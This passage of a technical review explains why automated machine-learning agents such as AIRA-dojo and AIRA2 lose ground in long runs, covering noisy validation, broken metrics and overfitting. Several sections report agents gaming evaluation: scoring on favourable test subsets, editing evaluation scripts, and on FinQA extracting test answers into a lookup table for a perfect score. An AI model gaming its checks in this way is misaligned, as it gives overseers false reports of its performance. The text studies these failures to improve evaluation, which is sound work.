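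Separate runs at each time limit are the better guide for choosing how long a limit to set. If each limit is double the previous one and gets the same number of runs, the whole series takes only about twice as many hours as the runs at the longest limit alone.

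## Selecting the wrong solution on a noisy validation score

In roughly one in ten of AIRA-dojo's 24-hour runs, the agent produced a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one. The simplest explanation is chance, because a validation score is an estimate from limited data, and an agent that picks the highest of several hundred estimates will tend to pick one that is too high.

### Why the highest score tends to be a lucky one

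Suppose a classifier labels 90% of new images correctly. On a validation set of 1,000 images, its measured accuracy will typically differ from that by about one percentage point, because some sets are easier than others. Random choices in splitting the data and training the model add more variation. The candidate with the highest score probably got it partly by luck, so the score tends to overestimate its true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

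A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Each candidate's true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its validation score is that quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Because quality and error have the same variance, a candidate's expected quality is half its validation score, or 1.5 for a candidate that scores 3. The agent submits the candidate with the highest score, while an oracle would submit the one with the highest true quality.

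| Candidates | Validation score of the agent's choice | True quality of the agent's choice | True quality of the oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The last column gives κ, the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Validation scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of them averages √2 κ, and half of that is quality. The agent therefore gets κ/√2, or 71% of what the oracle gets, however many candidates there are. The gap between the agent and the oracle grows from 0.45 with 10 candidates to 0.95 with 1,000.

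Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the general version. If true quality has standard deviation s and the validation error has standard deviation e, then on average

- true quality of the chosen candidate = κ s² / √(s² + e²)
- amount by which its validation score overstates that quality = κ e² / √(s² + e²)

Only errors that differ between candidates count towards e. If the validation set happens to be easy for every candidate, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same.

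Hu and Tang checked the theory on language models that rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. They scored every rewrite on 600 extra items to get a good estimate of its true quality. The formula predicted how much of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals was real, with an average error of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 16 validation items, between 1% and 51% of the advantage was real, depending on the setting.

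*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that the validation score identified the better of two machine-learning solutions 72.2% of the time. The model above gives 75%, so its assumption that errors are about as large as the differences in quality is fairly realistic. Some of the cases where the validation score picked the worse solution may have causes other than random error, such as test data that differ systematically from the training data.

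### Whether noise can make results fall

In the table, the agent's choice keeps improving as candidates accumulate. A new candidate replaces the old choice only if its validation score is higher, and a higher score means higher expected quality as long as all the candidates come from the same pool and have equally noisy scores. Noise of this kind explains slower gains and a gap between the agent and the oracle, but not an average decline like the one in AIRA-dojo's longest runs.

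Single runs can still decline through bad luck. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for such declines in published records of hyperparameter tuning, the automated search for good settings such as a model's learning rate. They compared the test error of the final choice with the lowest test error of any setting that had led on validation during the run. Among runs where tuning had measurably improved the result, about 60% ended with no loss. About 30% lost at least a tenth of the improvement, including 10% that lost all of it and ended with a setting worse than the first one tried.

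The tuning methods in these records tried settings at random or from a fixed list, so earlier scores couldn't influence later proposals. Choosing a solution by its noisy validation score can therefore undo a run's progress even when the search never adapts to the validation data. Some of the measured loss is due to luck, because the comparison uses the best of several noisy test results.

Noise can also lower the average result if later candidates are worse than earlier ones. Suppose the first candidate has quality 1 and every later one has quality 0, with the same validation error as before. After ten later candidates, the first still has the highest validation score 32% of the time, so the expected quality of the submission falls from 1 to 0.32. After a hundred, it falls to 0.08.

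When a language model revises something that already works, later candidates are often worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they started from. Even so, the declines in true accuracy were small. In a planned test on classifying banking queries with 16 validation items, validation accuracy rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Hu and Tang suggest that a candidate chosen by luck may be somewhat harder to replace, because later candidates have to beat its inflated score.

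The declines in AIRA-dojo could have arisen in this way, though inconsistent scoring and overfitting remain possible causes too.

### Using test scores at different stages of the search

Toledo and colleagues ran an experiment to find out where in the process noisy validation does its damage. An agent uses scores twice: during the search, to decide which candidates to develop, and at the end, to decide which one to submit. The team compared three arrangements:

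- validation scores for both the search and the final choice, which is the normal practice
- validation scores for the search and test scores for the final choice
- test scores for both

Using test scores only to choose the final solution raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. The table shows the gain from using test scores throughout, and how much of that gain comes from the final choice.

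| Agent | Gain in medal rate from test scores throughout | Share recovered by the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 9.4 points | All |
| Evolutionary search | 12.4 points | All |
| Greedy search with improved operators | 15 points | More than 60% |
| AIDE | 16.6 points | More than 60% |

Noisy validation scores apparently did little harm during the search for the tree-search and evolutionary agents. These agents produced candidates as good as those from a search guided by test scores, but did not submit them. For the two greedy agents, misdirected search accounts for up to 40% of the loss, or about six points. A greedy agent builds on one candidate at a time, so a single lucky score can probably send many steps in the wrong direction, whereas the other agents spread their work over several candidates.

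These are large effects. Under normal selection, AIDE and the tree-search agent were only eight points apart.

To see how far down the validation ranking the good candidates were, Toledo and colleagues then took the k candidates with the highest validation scores and counted only the best test score among them. With k = 3, the medal rate was already about 10 points higher than with a single submission. Picking k candidates at random did worse, so validation scores are useful for identifying a small group of strong candidates, but they are less reliable for ranking the candidates within it.

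In the normal model with 100 candidates, the best of the top three by validation score has an average quality of about 2.2, compared with 1.77 for the top one and 2.51 for the best overall. Submitting three candidates would recover a little over half of the gap between the top one and the best overall. AIRA-dojo's agents recovered more than that, perhaps because a medal only requires a score above a threshold, which several of a run's candidates may reach.

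### How much of the oracle's advantage is luck

Oracle selection is also subject to a winner's curse. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors on 1,000 test examples are independent. The best of them will score a little over 92%, so the oracle appears to gain more than two points even though no candidate is better than any other. In practice the effect is smaller, because related candidates make many of the same mistakes. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same bias in rankings of language models and notes that keeping the test data private does not remove it.

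Adding a test error to the normal model shows how much this could matter. If the test error is as large as the validation error and there are 100 candidates, the agent's choice has an average test score of 1.77 and the oracle's has 3.55. Both choices have an average true quality of 1.77, because the test score is no better a guide to quality than the validation score, so the whole gap in test scores is luck. If the test error is half as large as the validation error, the gap is 1.03, of which 0.47 is a real difference in quality.

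AIRA-dojo's 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what better final selection could add, and no rule that works without the test labels could capture all of that gain. The gains from using test scores throughout the search are inflated too, since those searches could adapt to the test set. Researchers could get a fairer estimate with a second hidden test set, by choosing the best candidate on one set and measuring it on the other.

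Cole and colleagues made this kind of correction for OWE-Bench, where the grader scores an agent's last submission. Across runs with at least two different submissions, the best submission's reward was an average of 0.018 higher than the last one's. On the concrete and computer-aided design tasks, most of the difference was grading noise, and only about 0.003 remained after they adjusted for it.

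They also tested a selection rule on 576 new runs of two tasks. They saved each agent's work at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run and added these copies to its submissions. In hindsight, the best version beat the final one by 0.028. Picking the version with the best score on the cases the agent could test against captured none of this apparent gain, changing the result by −0.0008 (95% confidence interval −0.0040 to 0.0023). AIRA-dojo's agents choose from a large collection of separate programs, and OWE-Bench's agents may have less to gain from selection than they do if their last version is usually close to their best.

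Toledo and colleagues call the loss in their experiment "systematic overfitting", a phrase that covers several mechanisms. Overfitting usually means that the agent has fitted its solutions to peculiarities of the validation data. A similar loss would appear if the agent had made every candidate without seeing any scores and then picked the highest-scoring one, or if each candidate ran its own test and the most lenient test produced the highest score. The three-way experiment measures the combined effect and can't separate these causes, which call for different remedies.

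### Evaluating candidates more than once

The most direct way to reduce random error is to average several evaluations of each candidate. In the normal model with 100 candidates, four independent evaluations of each would halve the error and raise the quality of the agent's choice from 1.77 to 2.24. If an extra evaluation takes as much compute as a new candidate, the agent could instead produce 400 candidates and evaluate each once, for a quality of 2.10. Early in a search, new candidates help more. Evaluating 40 candidates once each gives 1.53, while evaluating 10 candidates four times each gives 1.38. In a long search, re-evaluating existing candidates therefore eventually becomes more useful than producing new ones, and an agent can save compute by re-evaluating only the highest-scoring candidates.

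New data splits and random seeds average out the noise from splitting and training, but not the noise from having a particular set of labelled examples, so real gains will be smaller than in the model.

Schneider and colleagues measured the effect of repeated evaluation in 14,400 hyperparameter searches, each with 500 settings. The odds that the final choice was worse than an earlier one were about 25% lower with five-fold cross-validation than with a single held-out split, and about 38% lower when the cross-validation was repeated five times. They were 47% lower with 5,000 labelled examples than with 500. AIRA-dojo's agents already use five-fold cross-validation, so repeating it five times would give them only the difference between the 25% and 38% reductions, and would take five times as much training compute.

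More validation data also helped some of Hu and Tang's loops. On question classification, going from 16 to 256 validation items raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. On school mathematics problems, it made no detectable difference. The larger set also meant running sixteen times as many items in each evaluation.

Re-evaluation can change which method appears better. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for auxiliary reward functions in reinforcement learning. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, found a candidate that scored 0.707 over three random seeds per task, while the best candidate from random search scored 0.610. With ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, and the best of them scored 0.596, compared with 0.632 for random search. The winner's curse could explain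 these drops, but not why all three random-search finalists scored higher. The new seeds may have suited the random-search finalists better.

### Requiring a clear margin

An agent can also keep its current solution unless a new candidate is clearly better. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes an industrial system that uses this rule when improving recommendation models. In each round, the system runs a probe to estimate how much results vary from training alone, and a candidate must beat that probe by a fixed margin. The final model increased search volume by 0.23% in a live experiment, but there was no comparison without the margin, so the margin's contribution is unknown.

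A strict rule for accepting changes can reject real improvements along with lucky ones. When Hu and Tang required a statistically significant improvement before accepting each change, their two models ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on question classification than when they kept whatever scored higher. The validation sets were too small for most real improvements to reach significance.

Adjusting the winner's score downwards gives a more accurate estimate of how good the submission is, but it may not change which candidate the agent selects. If all candidates have equally noisy scores, the adjustment shrinks every score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the choice only when some scores are more reliable than others, for example because the agent evaluated some candidates more often.

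### Holding back a separate selection set

Another idea is to keep some labelled data out of the search and use it only for the final choice. The agent then can't tailor its solutions to that data. But the final choice is still the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores, and splitting the labels makes each set smaller and its scores noisier. In the normal model with 100 candidates, choosing on half of the labels gives a quality of 1.45, compared with 1.77 when the agent uses all of them.

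In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reserved 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% for choosing the final solution, and computed both scores outside the agent's control. Choosing on the second set instead of the first made only a marginal difference. After 24 hours, the chosen solutions were still about four percentile points below the oracle, though some of that gap was presumably due to luck in the test scores.

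Two other studies also found no benefit from holding back data for selection. Lévesque's study of 118 datasets, reviewed by Schneider and colleagues, found that a separate selection set made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning. Hu and Tang's loops chose a candidate on half of the validation items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. They ended 1.6 points lower on average than with the simple rule, a difference within the margin of error.

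Some newer agents set aside data on their own initiative to choose which version to submit. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents train models, Claude Opus 5.5 reserved 56 tasks and used them to choose an earlier version over its last, and GPT-6.1 Sol did much the same with 26. Claude Opus 5 submitted its last version, and its result was within noise of the other two. Because different models used the two approaches, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit from reserving tasks for selection.

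### Making the scores comparable

Brilliantov and colleagues tested three remedies on 29 MLE-bench tasks. Their agent spent 12 hours on independent attempts and used best-of-K selection to choose among them. The agent normally designs a separate validation split for each attempt, so one attempt may score higher than another only because its split is easier.

In the first version, the prompt contained strict validation rules. In the second, the run began with a simple baseline solution and a carefully designed validation split, and every later attempt started from that workspace. In the third, the harness set aside validation data and hid its labels from the agent. The figures are average percentile ranks.

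| Version | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 62.56 | 67.99 | 5.43 |
| Strict validation rules | 63.74 | 67.57 | 3.83 |
| Shared baseline | 61.24 | 63.26 | 2.02 |
| Hidden validation data | 61.55 | 66.03 | 4.48 |

The shared baseline reduced the gap the most, but it also produced the worst submissions. Its attempts all began from the same code, so they probably varied less and included fewer outstanding candidates to miss. In the normal model too, when candidates hardly differ in quality, the gap almost disappears and so does the benefit of having many of them. A smaller selection gap is therefore a poor goal in itself.

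The strict rules gave slightly better submissions than the original version, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, and the researchers caution against strong conclusions. The version with hidden data divided the data using the benchmark's own scripts, which an agent wouldn't have on a new problem. It also left less data for training.

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that how comparable the scores are matters more than how many candidates there are. In their 24-hour experiments, the gap between the oracle and submitted results was 6.8 percentile points for independent attempts and 1.9 for a single continuous session, which can reuse one validation procedure throughout. Running three such sessions in parallel on 14 tasks raised the oracle result from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted result only from 66.5 to 67.8. They have not tested the explanation directly, which would require varying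 the number of validation methods while keeping the number of candidates fixed.

### Combining candidates

An agent can combine the predictions of several candidates instead of selecting one. For squared error, the error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average of the individual errors, and it is smaller whenever the predictions disagree. This protects against choosing an unusually bad candidate. The combination can still be worse than its best member, especially if it includes weak ones.

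*MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that combines several final solutions. The agent proposes a way to combine them, runs the result and records its validation score. It repeats this for a set number of rounds, using the earlier scores to plan new combinations, and submits the one that scored highest. The agent is still selecting on a noisy score, but the combinations probably differ less in true quality than the original candidates did, so a wrong choice should do less harm.

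Submitting several candidates separately would avoid even that choice, and AIRA-dojo's top-three result suggests it could help considerably. As with pass@k, someone then has to identify the best one. A company could do this by trying three models on a small share of its users, but MLE-bench allows only one submission per run, so the agent has to choose.

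## Inconsistent and broken evaluation

When candidate programs test themselves, some use an unusually easy test and others contain a mistake that makes the score meaningless. These errors can be more harmful than ordinary noise because a single one can determine what the agent submits for the rest of the run.

### Scores from different splits

In the bike-sharing competition, an early program might validate on random folds, which are easier to predict than the real test data. Suppose it prints an error of 0.30 but would score 0.40 on the test data. A later program validates on the last four labelled days of each month, which is closer to the real task. It prints an error of 0.38 and would score 0.37 on the test data. The later program is better, but the harness keeps the earlier one because its printed error is lower.

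To replace the current submission, any program with a realistic split now needs an error below 0.30, which may be impossible with the available data. The agent can keep producing better models for days without changing its submission.

The easy split also affects which candidates the agent develops. When a backbone improves a program, it usually keeps most of the code, probably including the split. The descendants of the program with random folds then get inflated scores too, and a greedy search develops mostly those. If one of them switches to a realistic split, its score gets worse and the search drops it. Over time, the search selects for lenient tests as well as good models. Tree search and evolutionary search visit other branches more often, but they also compare scores from different splits.

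Research code outside Kaggle gives agents even more freedom over how they are evaluated. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a pilot study on 12 tasks from five scientific benchmarks, in which an agent received the original paper, code and data and tried to improve the reported metric. Its failures included scoring itself on a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, and changing the evaluation script to favour its own model. The paper calls these failures "evaluation gaming" but notes that they need not be deliberate, since scientific code often lacks fixed splits or a clear definition of the metric. An agent that has to fill in those details can easily choose ones that raise its score.

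### A perfect score for any prediction

Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a detailed example of a test that doesn't work at all, from an agent's attempt at the Chatbot Arena competition. Entrants predict whether a person preferred chatbot A's answer, chatbot B's answer, or neither. The metric is log loss, which is the average over all examples of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A model that gives every outcome a probability of one third scores 1.10, and a perfect model scores 0.

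The agent's program went wrong in three steps:

1. The training file records the outcome in three columns, with a 1 in the column for the outcome that occurred. The program needed one label per row, so it looked up which column held the 1. A comment in the code says that this gives 0, 1 or 2, but the command returns the column's name, such as "winner_model_b".
2. To compute the validation score, the program called scikit-learn's *log_loss*, a function from a widely used Python library. It told the function that the possible labels were the numbers 0, 1 and 2.
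3. None of the true labels matched those numbers, so the function found no correct outcome for any example. It had nothing to add up and returned 0.0.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the fault with three examples and arbitrary predictions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The correct log loss for those examples is 1.20, which is worse than guessing, but the function returned 0.0.

Log loss can't go below zero, so no later candidate can beat a candidate that scores 0.0 because of a bug. Descendants that keep the bug also score 0.0, while a descendant that fixes it scores something like 1.0, which looks much worse, so the search discards it. The model with the perfect score was unremarkable, but a search that selects by score will submit it however long the run continues.

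The remedies for ordinary noise don't help here. Five-fold cross-validation just averages five zeros. A rule that requires a clear margin immediately accepts the broken candidate, and a separate selection set doesn't help if the same faulty code computes the score on it. The agent needs a score from code that the candidate program doesn't control, or at least a check that flags implausibly good results.

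scikit-learn's *Version 1.7* (2025) fixes this particular fault. The function now stops with an error if a true label is missing from the list of possible labels, so the agent would see a crash and repair it. Many other mistakes still produce a number without any warning, and most are harder to notice than a perfect score.

*Build, Don't Play* (2026) reports a more plausible-looking gain, from research agents developing a program that plays the strategy game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The agents added a search that tried moves on copies of the current game, and the program's win rate appeared to rise by 23.6 percentage points. But the copies had the same random-number state as the original, so the search had access to the real future shop offers and combat results. When each copy used fresh random numbers, the gain disappeared (−0.65 points, ±1.14).

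The same project found that a test can be flawed even when it agrees with outside results. Its simulated test once matched the program's results in live games only because two errors cancelled out. The simulated opponents were too strong late in the game, and the simulation overstated how fast the program's own position grew.

### How rare errors can cause a reversal

Broken scores can make the average result fall even in the normal model used for ordinary noise. Suppose each candidate also has a small chance q of containing a bug that gives it a perfect score, and that broken candidates have an average quality of 0, like candidates in general.

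The agent submits a broken candidate whenever the run has produced one. The chance that K candidates include none is (1 − q)^K, and in that case the agent gets the usual κ/√2. The expected quality of its submission is therefore

(1 − q)^K × κ/√2

| Candidates | No broken candidates | 1 in 1,000 broken | 1 in 100 broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 | 0.00 |

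With 1% of candidates broken, expected quality peaks at about 1.08 after 20 to 25 candidates and then falls. By 1,000 candidates, the run has almost certainly produced a broken one, and all the benefit of searching is gone. With 0.1% broken, the peak comes between 100 and 200 candidates. In both cases the oracle curve keeps rising.

In this model, each run improves until its first broken candidate appears, then drops at once and stays at the lower level. Only the average over many runs declines gradually, because the drops come at different times. A false perfect score would also raise the agent's apparent performance, so this mechanism could produce the pattern in AIRA-dojo's long runs, where the perceived medal rate rose while the actual one fell. Researchers could test for it by checking whether the drops in individual runs coincide with implausibly good validation scores.

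The model is exaggerated in one respect, because many bugs inflate a score without making it unbeatable, so a later candidate can still overtake the broken one.

### How AIRA2 scores its candidates

Researchers at Meta released AIRA2 in March 2026. They designed its scoring system partly to test whether agents' performance declines during long runs because the agents overfit or because the evaluation is unreliable.

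A central program, the orchestrator, manages AIRA2's shared population and its eight workers, each with an H200 GPU, 12 CPU cores and 120 GB of memory. A worker usually revises one parent solution, but combines two in 15% of cases. AIDE has the backbone write a complete program in one response, whereas an AIRA2 worker runs a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning, running commands and reading the results until it has a solution to submit. Within a single task, the agent can inspect the data, try a small experiment and repair a crash.

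Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the scoring system Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, the researchers divide the labelled data at random. The agents train on 80%, another 10% forms a search set, and the last 10% forms a selection set. Every candidate in every repeated run uses the same division.
2. The agents see the labels of the training data only.
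3. When a worker submits a solution, the orchestrator runs it in a separate, identical software environment and computes its score on the search set. The agent receives the score and nothing else.
4. These scores determine which candidates become parents.
5. When time runs out, the orchestrator submits the candidate with the best score on the selection set. It doesn't retrain the model on the 20% of the data that it held back.

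An agent can still make the log-loss mistake in its own experiments, but the orchestrator computes the official score with its own code, so the mistake no longer determines which candidate wins. The fixed split also makes the candidates' scores comparable.

In exchange, the protocol's scores are somewhat less precise. With 10,000 labelled examples, five-fold cross-validation scores a program on all of them, while the search set has only 1,000, so the sampling error is about three times larger. The model also trains on less data.

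A consistent score can still be wrong. On the bike data, Hambardzumyan and colleagues' random split would inflate every candidate's score, just as random folds do, and the ranking could favour models that exploit neighbouring hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to prepare a suitable split for each new task, and expect that agents could do this instead.

### Results with and without the protocol

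The main experiments used the 30-task subset of MLE-bench, with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the backbone and three 72-hour runs per task. AIRA2 reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. The best other agent, MARS+, reached 69.9 in 24 hours. It had two GPUs to AIRA2's eight, but could train on all of the labelled data. With Gemini 3.1, AIRA2 reached 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72, while the best other agent reached 72.7.

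Improvement between hours 24 and 72 was broad but uneven. With Gemini 3.0, the average result fell on only two of the 30 tasks, by about two points each, but six tasks accounted for roughly 70% of the total gain. The largest gain came in a competition on rating pet photos, where the average rose from the 63rd to the 89th percentile.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the protocol's contribution by running AIRA2 without it, so that the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. The table gives average percentile ranks with standard errors.

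| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
| Without the protocol | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

These differences are about three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. At 72 hours, removing the protocol reduced performance more than any other change the team tested, including going from eight GPUs to one.

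### The argument that earlier agents did not overfit

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that "evaluation noise" caused the declines that earlier researchers had put down to overfitting. By this they mean lucky splits and spurious successes such as the log-loss bug. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When agents score their own candidates, test performance peaks early and then gets worse, as Toledo and colleagues found.
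2. When the evaluation is fixed and outside the agents' control, test performance keeps improving for 72 hours.
3. The search still uses the same search set over and over. If agents were fitting their solutions to its peculiarities, the candidate with the best search-set score would eventually start to do worse on the test data.
4. That candidate's test performance kept rising. Choosing the final candidate on the selection set, which had played no part in the search, made only a marginal difference.
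5. Repeated use of one validation set therefore did little harm, and the earlier declines came from inconsistent evaluation.

The comparison between the two hidden sets is good evidence that AIRA2's search did not adapt strongly to the search set. If it had, scores on that set would have become a poor guide to quality, and selecting candidates with the untouched selection set would have given noticeably better ones.

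It is weaker evidence about AIRA-dojo, where candidate programs computed their own scores and so had access to the validation labels. Hiding the labels may prevent overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave research agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. AIRA-dojo's agents had no such extreme instruction. But the experiment shows that agents can overfit badly when they have the validation data, so AIRA2's protocol could have removed real overfitting as well as inconsistent scoring.

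AIRA2's runs may also have been too short to overfit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that one worker produces 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks, so eight workers would produce 24 to 480 in three days. They acknowledge that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

### Whether the results without the protocol declined

The claim that performance got worse without the protocol is less well supported than the rest of the argument. In the table, the average goes from 56.8 at 24 hours to 56.3 at 72, a change far too small to count as a decline, while the medal rate rises slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the curve as both degrading and stagnating, and "stagnating" fits these numbers better. Performance could have peaked and fallen back between the two measurements, but three time points are too few to show it. The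 evidence for a true reversal comes mainly from AIRA-dojo.

The reported size of the protocol's effect also differs between the text and the table. The text gives an advantage of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, while the table implies 15.0 and 19.7. The medal rates fit 101 runs without the protocol and 90 with it, so the difference may arise because the two averages don't weight every task equally and the text uses a different selection of runs. The effect is large in both sets of figures.

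### When the advantage appears

The version with the protocol finished 19.7 points ahead, but it already led by 16.5 points after three hours. If inconsistent scoring gradually corrupted a run, the gap should have started small and grown. Between hours 3 and 24, the gap narrowed slightly, as the version without the protocol gained 13.4 points and the version with it gained 11.9. The gap widened only after the first day, when the version with the protocol gained 4.2 points and the other lost 0.5.

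In three hours, eight workers use 24 GPU-hours, as much as an AIRA-dojo agent used in a whole day, so some runs could already have produced a broken candidate by then. But 72 hours give the agents 24 times as long to make mistakes. If every candidate on every task had the same small chance of being broken, most of the damage should have come after the first three hours.

The timing makes more sense if scoring errors are common on some tasks and rare on others. An awkward metric or unusual data format might cause errors for most agents within hours, while a simpler competition might never cause them. The gold-medal rates are consistent with this. After 24 hours, AIRA2 won gold in 32.2% of runs with the protocol and 30.7% without it, even though the average percentile ranks were 15 points apart. The protocol apparently made little difference to runs that were going very well and helped much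 more with runs that would otherwise have ended far down the leaderboard. The standard errors on the gold rates are about five points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Speed could also explain part of the early advantage. An agent that uses five-fold cross-validation has to train each model five times, while a solution scored on a fixed search set may need only one training run. Agents without the protocol also have to write their own evaluation code. They probably tested fewer ideas in the same number of hours.

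### Separating the protocol's parts

The protocol fixes the split, hides the labels, moves scoring into separate code and adds a selection set, all together. Only the selection set's effect was measured separately, and it was marginal. The rest of the advantage could come from any of the other changes or from faster experiments.

Further versions of AIRA2 could separate the effects of inconsistent splits, scoring bugs and visible labels. In one, the agents would score themselves on a fixed split with visible labels. If this version did as well as the full protocol, consistency would be enough. In another, the orchestrator would score each candidate with reliable code but on a new random split. Good results would suggest that bugs were the main problem, because candidates could still get lucky splits. A third version would use fixed splits and outside scoring but show the agents the labels,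 to test whether hiding the labels prevents overfitting.

The benefit of hidden scoring probably depends a good deal on the system. When Brilliantov and colleagues hid validation data from agents that made independent attempts, the submitted solutions were slightly worse than without hidden scoring, rather than 15 points better. Their agents used a newer backbone, GLM 5.2, and could run and check their code in a full coding environment, so they may have made fewer gross errors.

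Inconsistent scores can still hurt the results of capable agents when several of them work together. In a variant of their test with three parallel sessions, Brilliantov and colleagues let the sessions send each other messages. The best candidates were about as good as those from a single session, with an average oracle percentile rank of 68.6 compared with 69.3, but the submitted candidates averaged 58.9, compared with 66.5 for the single session. Almost all of the loss came from choosing between candidates. The experiment doesn't establish why, but each session could still design its own validation procedure, and exchanging messages doesn't make the scores comparable.

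### Shortcuts that hidden scoring does not stop

Outside scoring protects against faulty test code, but a solution that obtained the answers elsewhere still gets full marks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found this when they ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research. The agent beat the best published result on 11 of them. The researchers then read all the solution code and found that only six of the 11 used clean methods. In four of those six, the agent predicted molecular properties with models it trained from scratch.

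The worst of the other five was on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. In one of four runs, the agent downloaded the dataset's public code repository, extracted the test answers and built a lookup table from them. It used its trained model only for questions it couldn't match, and scored a perfect 1.0, while the best published score was 0.78. On a task about identifying what pronouns refer to, the agent trained on a public file that contained the benchmark's test examples.

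No change to the split or the scoring code would have caught these solutions, because their predictions were correct. Cutting off internet access would block the downloads, but solutions could still use a pretrained model that had been trained on the test data. On a code-generation task, every run used a model whose training data probably included the benchmark or similar problems.

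## Overfitting through repeated use of one validation set

A long search scores programs on the same validation set hundreds of times. Each score carries a little information about the particular examples in that set, and an agent that keeps adjusting its programs in response may fit those examples instead of the underlying problem. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even when every score is correct and comparable. *AIRA_2* describes it as inevitable in longer searches, although its own comparison of search and selection sets showed little sign of it.

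### How it differs from selection error and broken metrics

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure adaptive overfitting by the adaptivity gap,

L_D(f) − L_S(f)

where L_S(f) is model f's error on the reused set S and L_D(f) is its expected error on new data from the same source. A positive gap means that the model looks better than it is.

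Selection error also produces a positive gap, but only for the winner. If an agent writes 100 programs without seeing any scores, their average score is not inflated, because good and bad luck balance out. If the agent instead sees each score and builds its next program on the current leader, the new program shares some of the leader's luck because it makes many of the same predictions. New candidates then score too high on average, even before selection. Researchers could look for this by rescoring every candidate on fresh data and checking whether the average overstatement grows during the run.

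Adaptive overfitting increases with repeated use of the validation set and decreases as the set gets larger. Scoring the model on new examples reveals it. A broken metric, by contrast, gives a false score from its first use, and the same faulty code would also give a false score on new examples.

### Why theory predicts it

Suppose a researcher fixes k models before looking at a validation set of n examples, and each example's error lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that any one model's score differs from its true value by more than ε at 2exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k scores is that far off is at most k times that bound. The error to allow for therefore grows only as √(log k / n), so going from a thousand models to a million raises it by about 40%.

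This reasoning fails if the researcher designs later models in response to earlier scores, because those models then depend on the validation data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the general study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They noted that when queries are answered with plain averages, the amount of data needed can grow in proportion to the number of queries if they are adaptive, but only with the logarithm of that number if they are fixed in advance.

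Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate the danger with an attack on a competition that has yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. Submit a new list that gives, for each example, the majority answer among the lists kept.

Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the final submission would score about 61% on the leaderboard but still only 50% on new data. Picking the best of the 1,000 lists would give about 52.6%, so most of the false gain comes from using the scores to build a new submission. In general, the false gain from this attack grows as √(k/n).

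Nobody trying to build a good model would work this way. The attack shows how much damage reuse can do in principle, but not how much it does in an ordinary search.

### Limiting what the feedback reveals

A follow-up paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), shows that the risk of overfitting depends on how much information the feedback carries. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, it has at most 2^k possible values, so there are at most 2^k analyses the researcher could try next. If each of those analyses would mislead with probability β when fixed in advance, the one the researcher chooses misleads with probability at most 2^k β, however the researcher responds to the feedback.

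One of their methods, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the researcher receives only the training score. Otherwise, Thresholdout returns the held-out score with random noise added, and after doing this a set number of times it stops returning scores.

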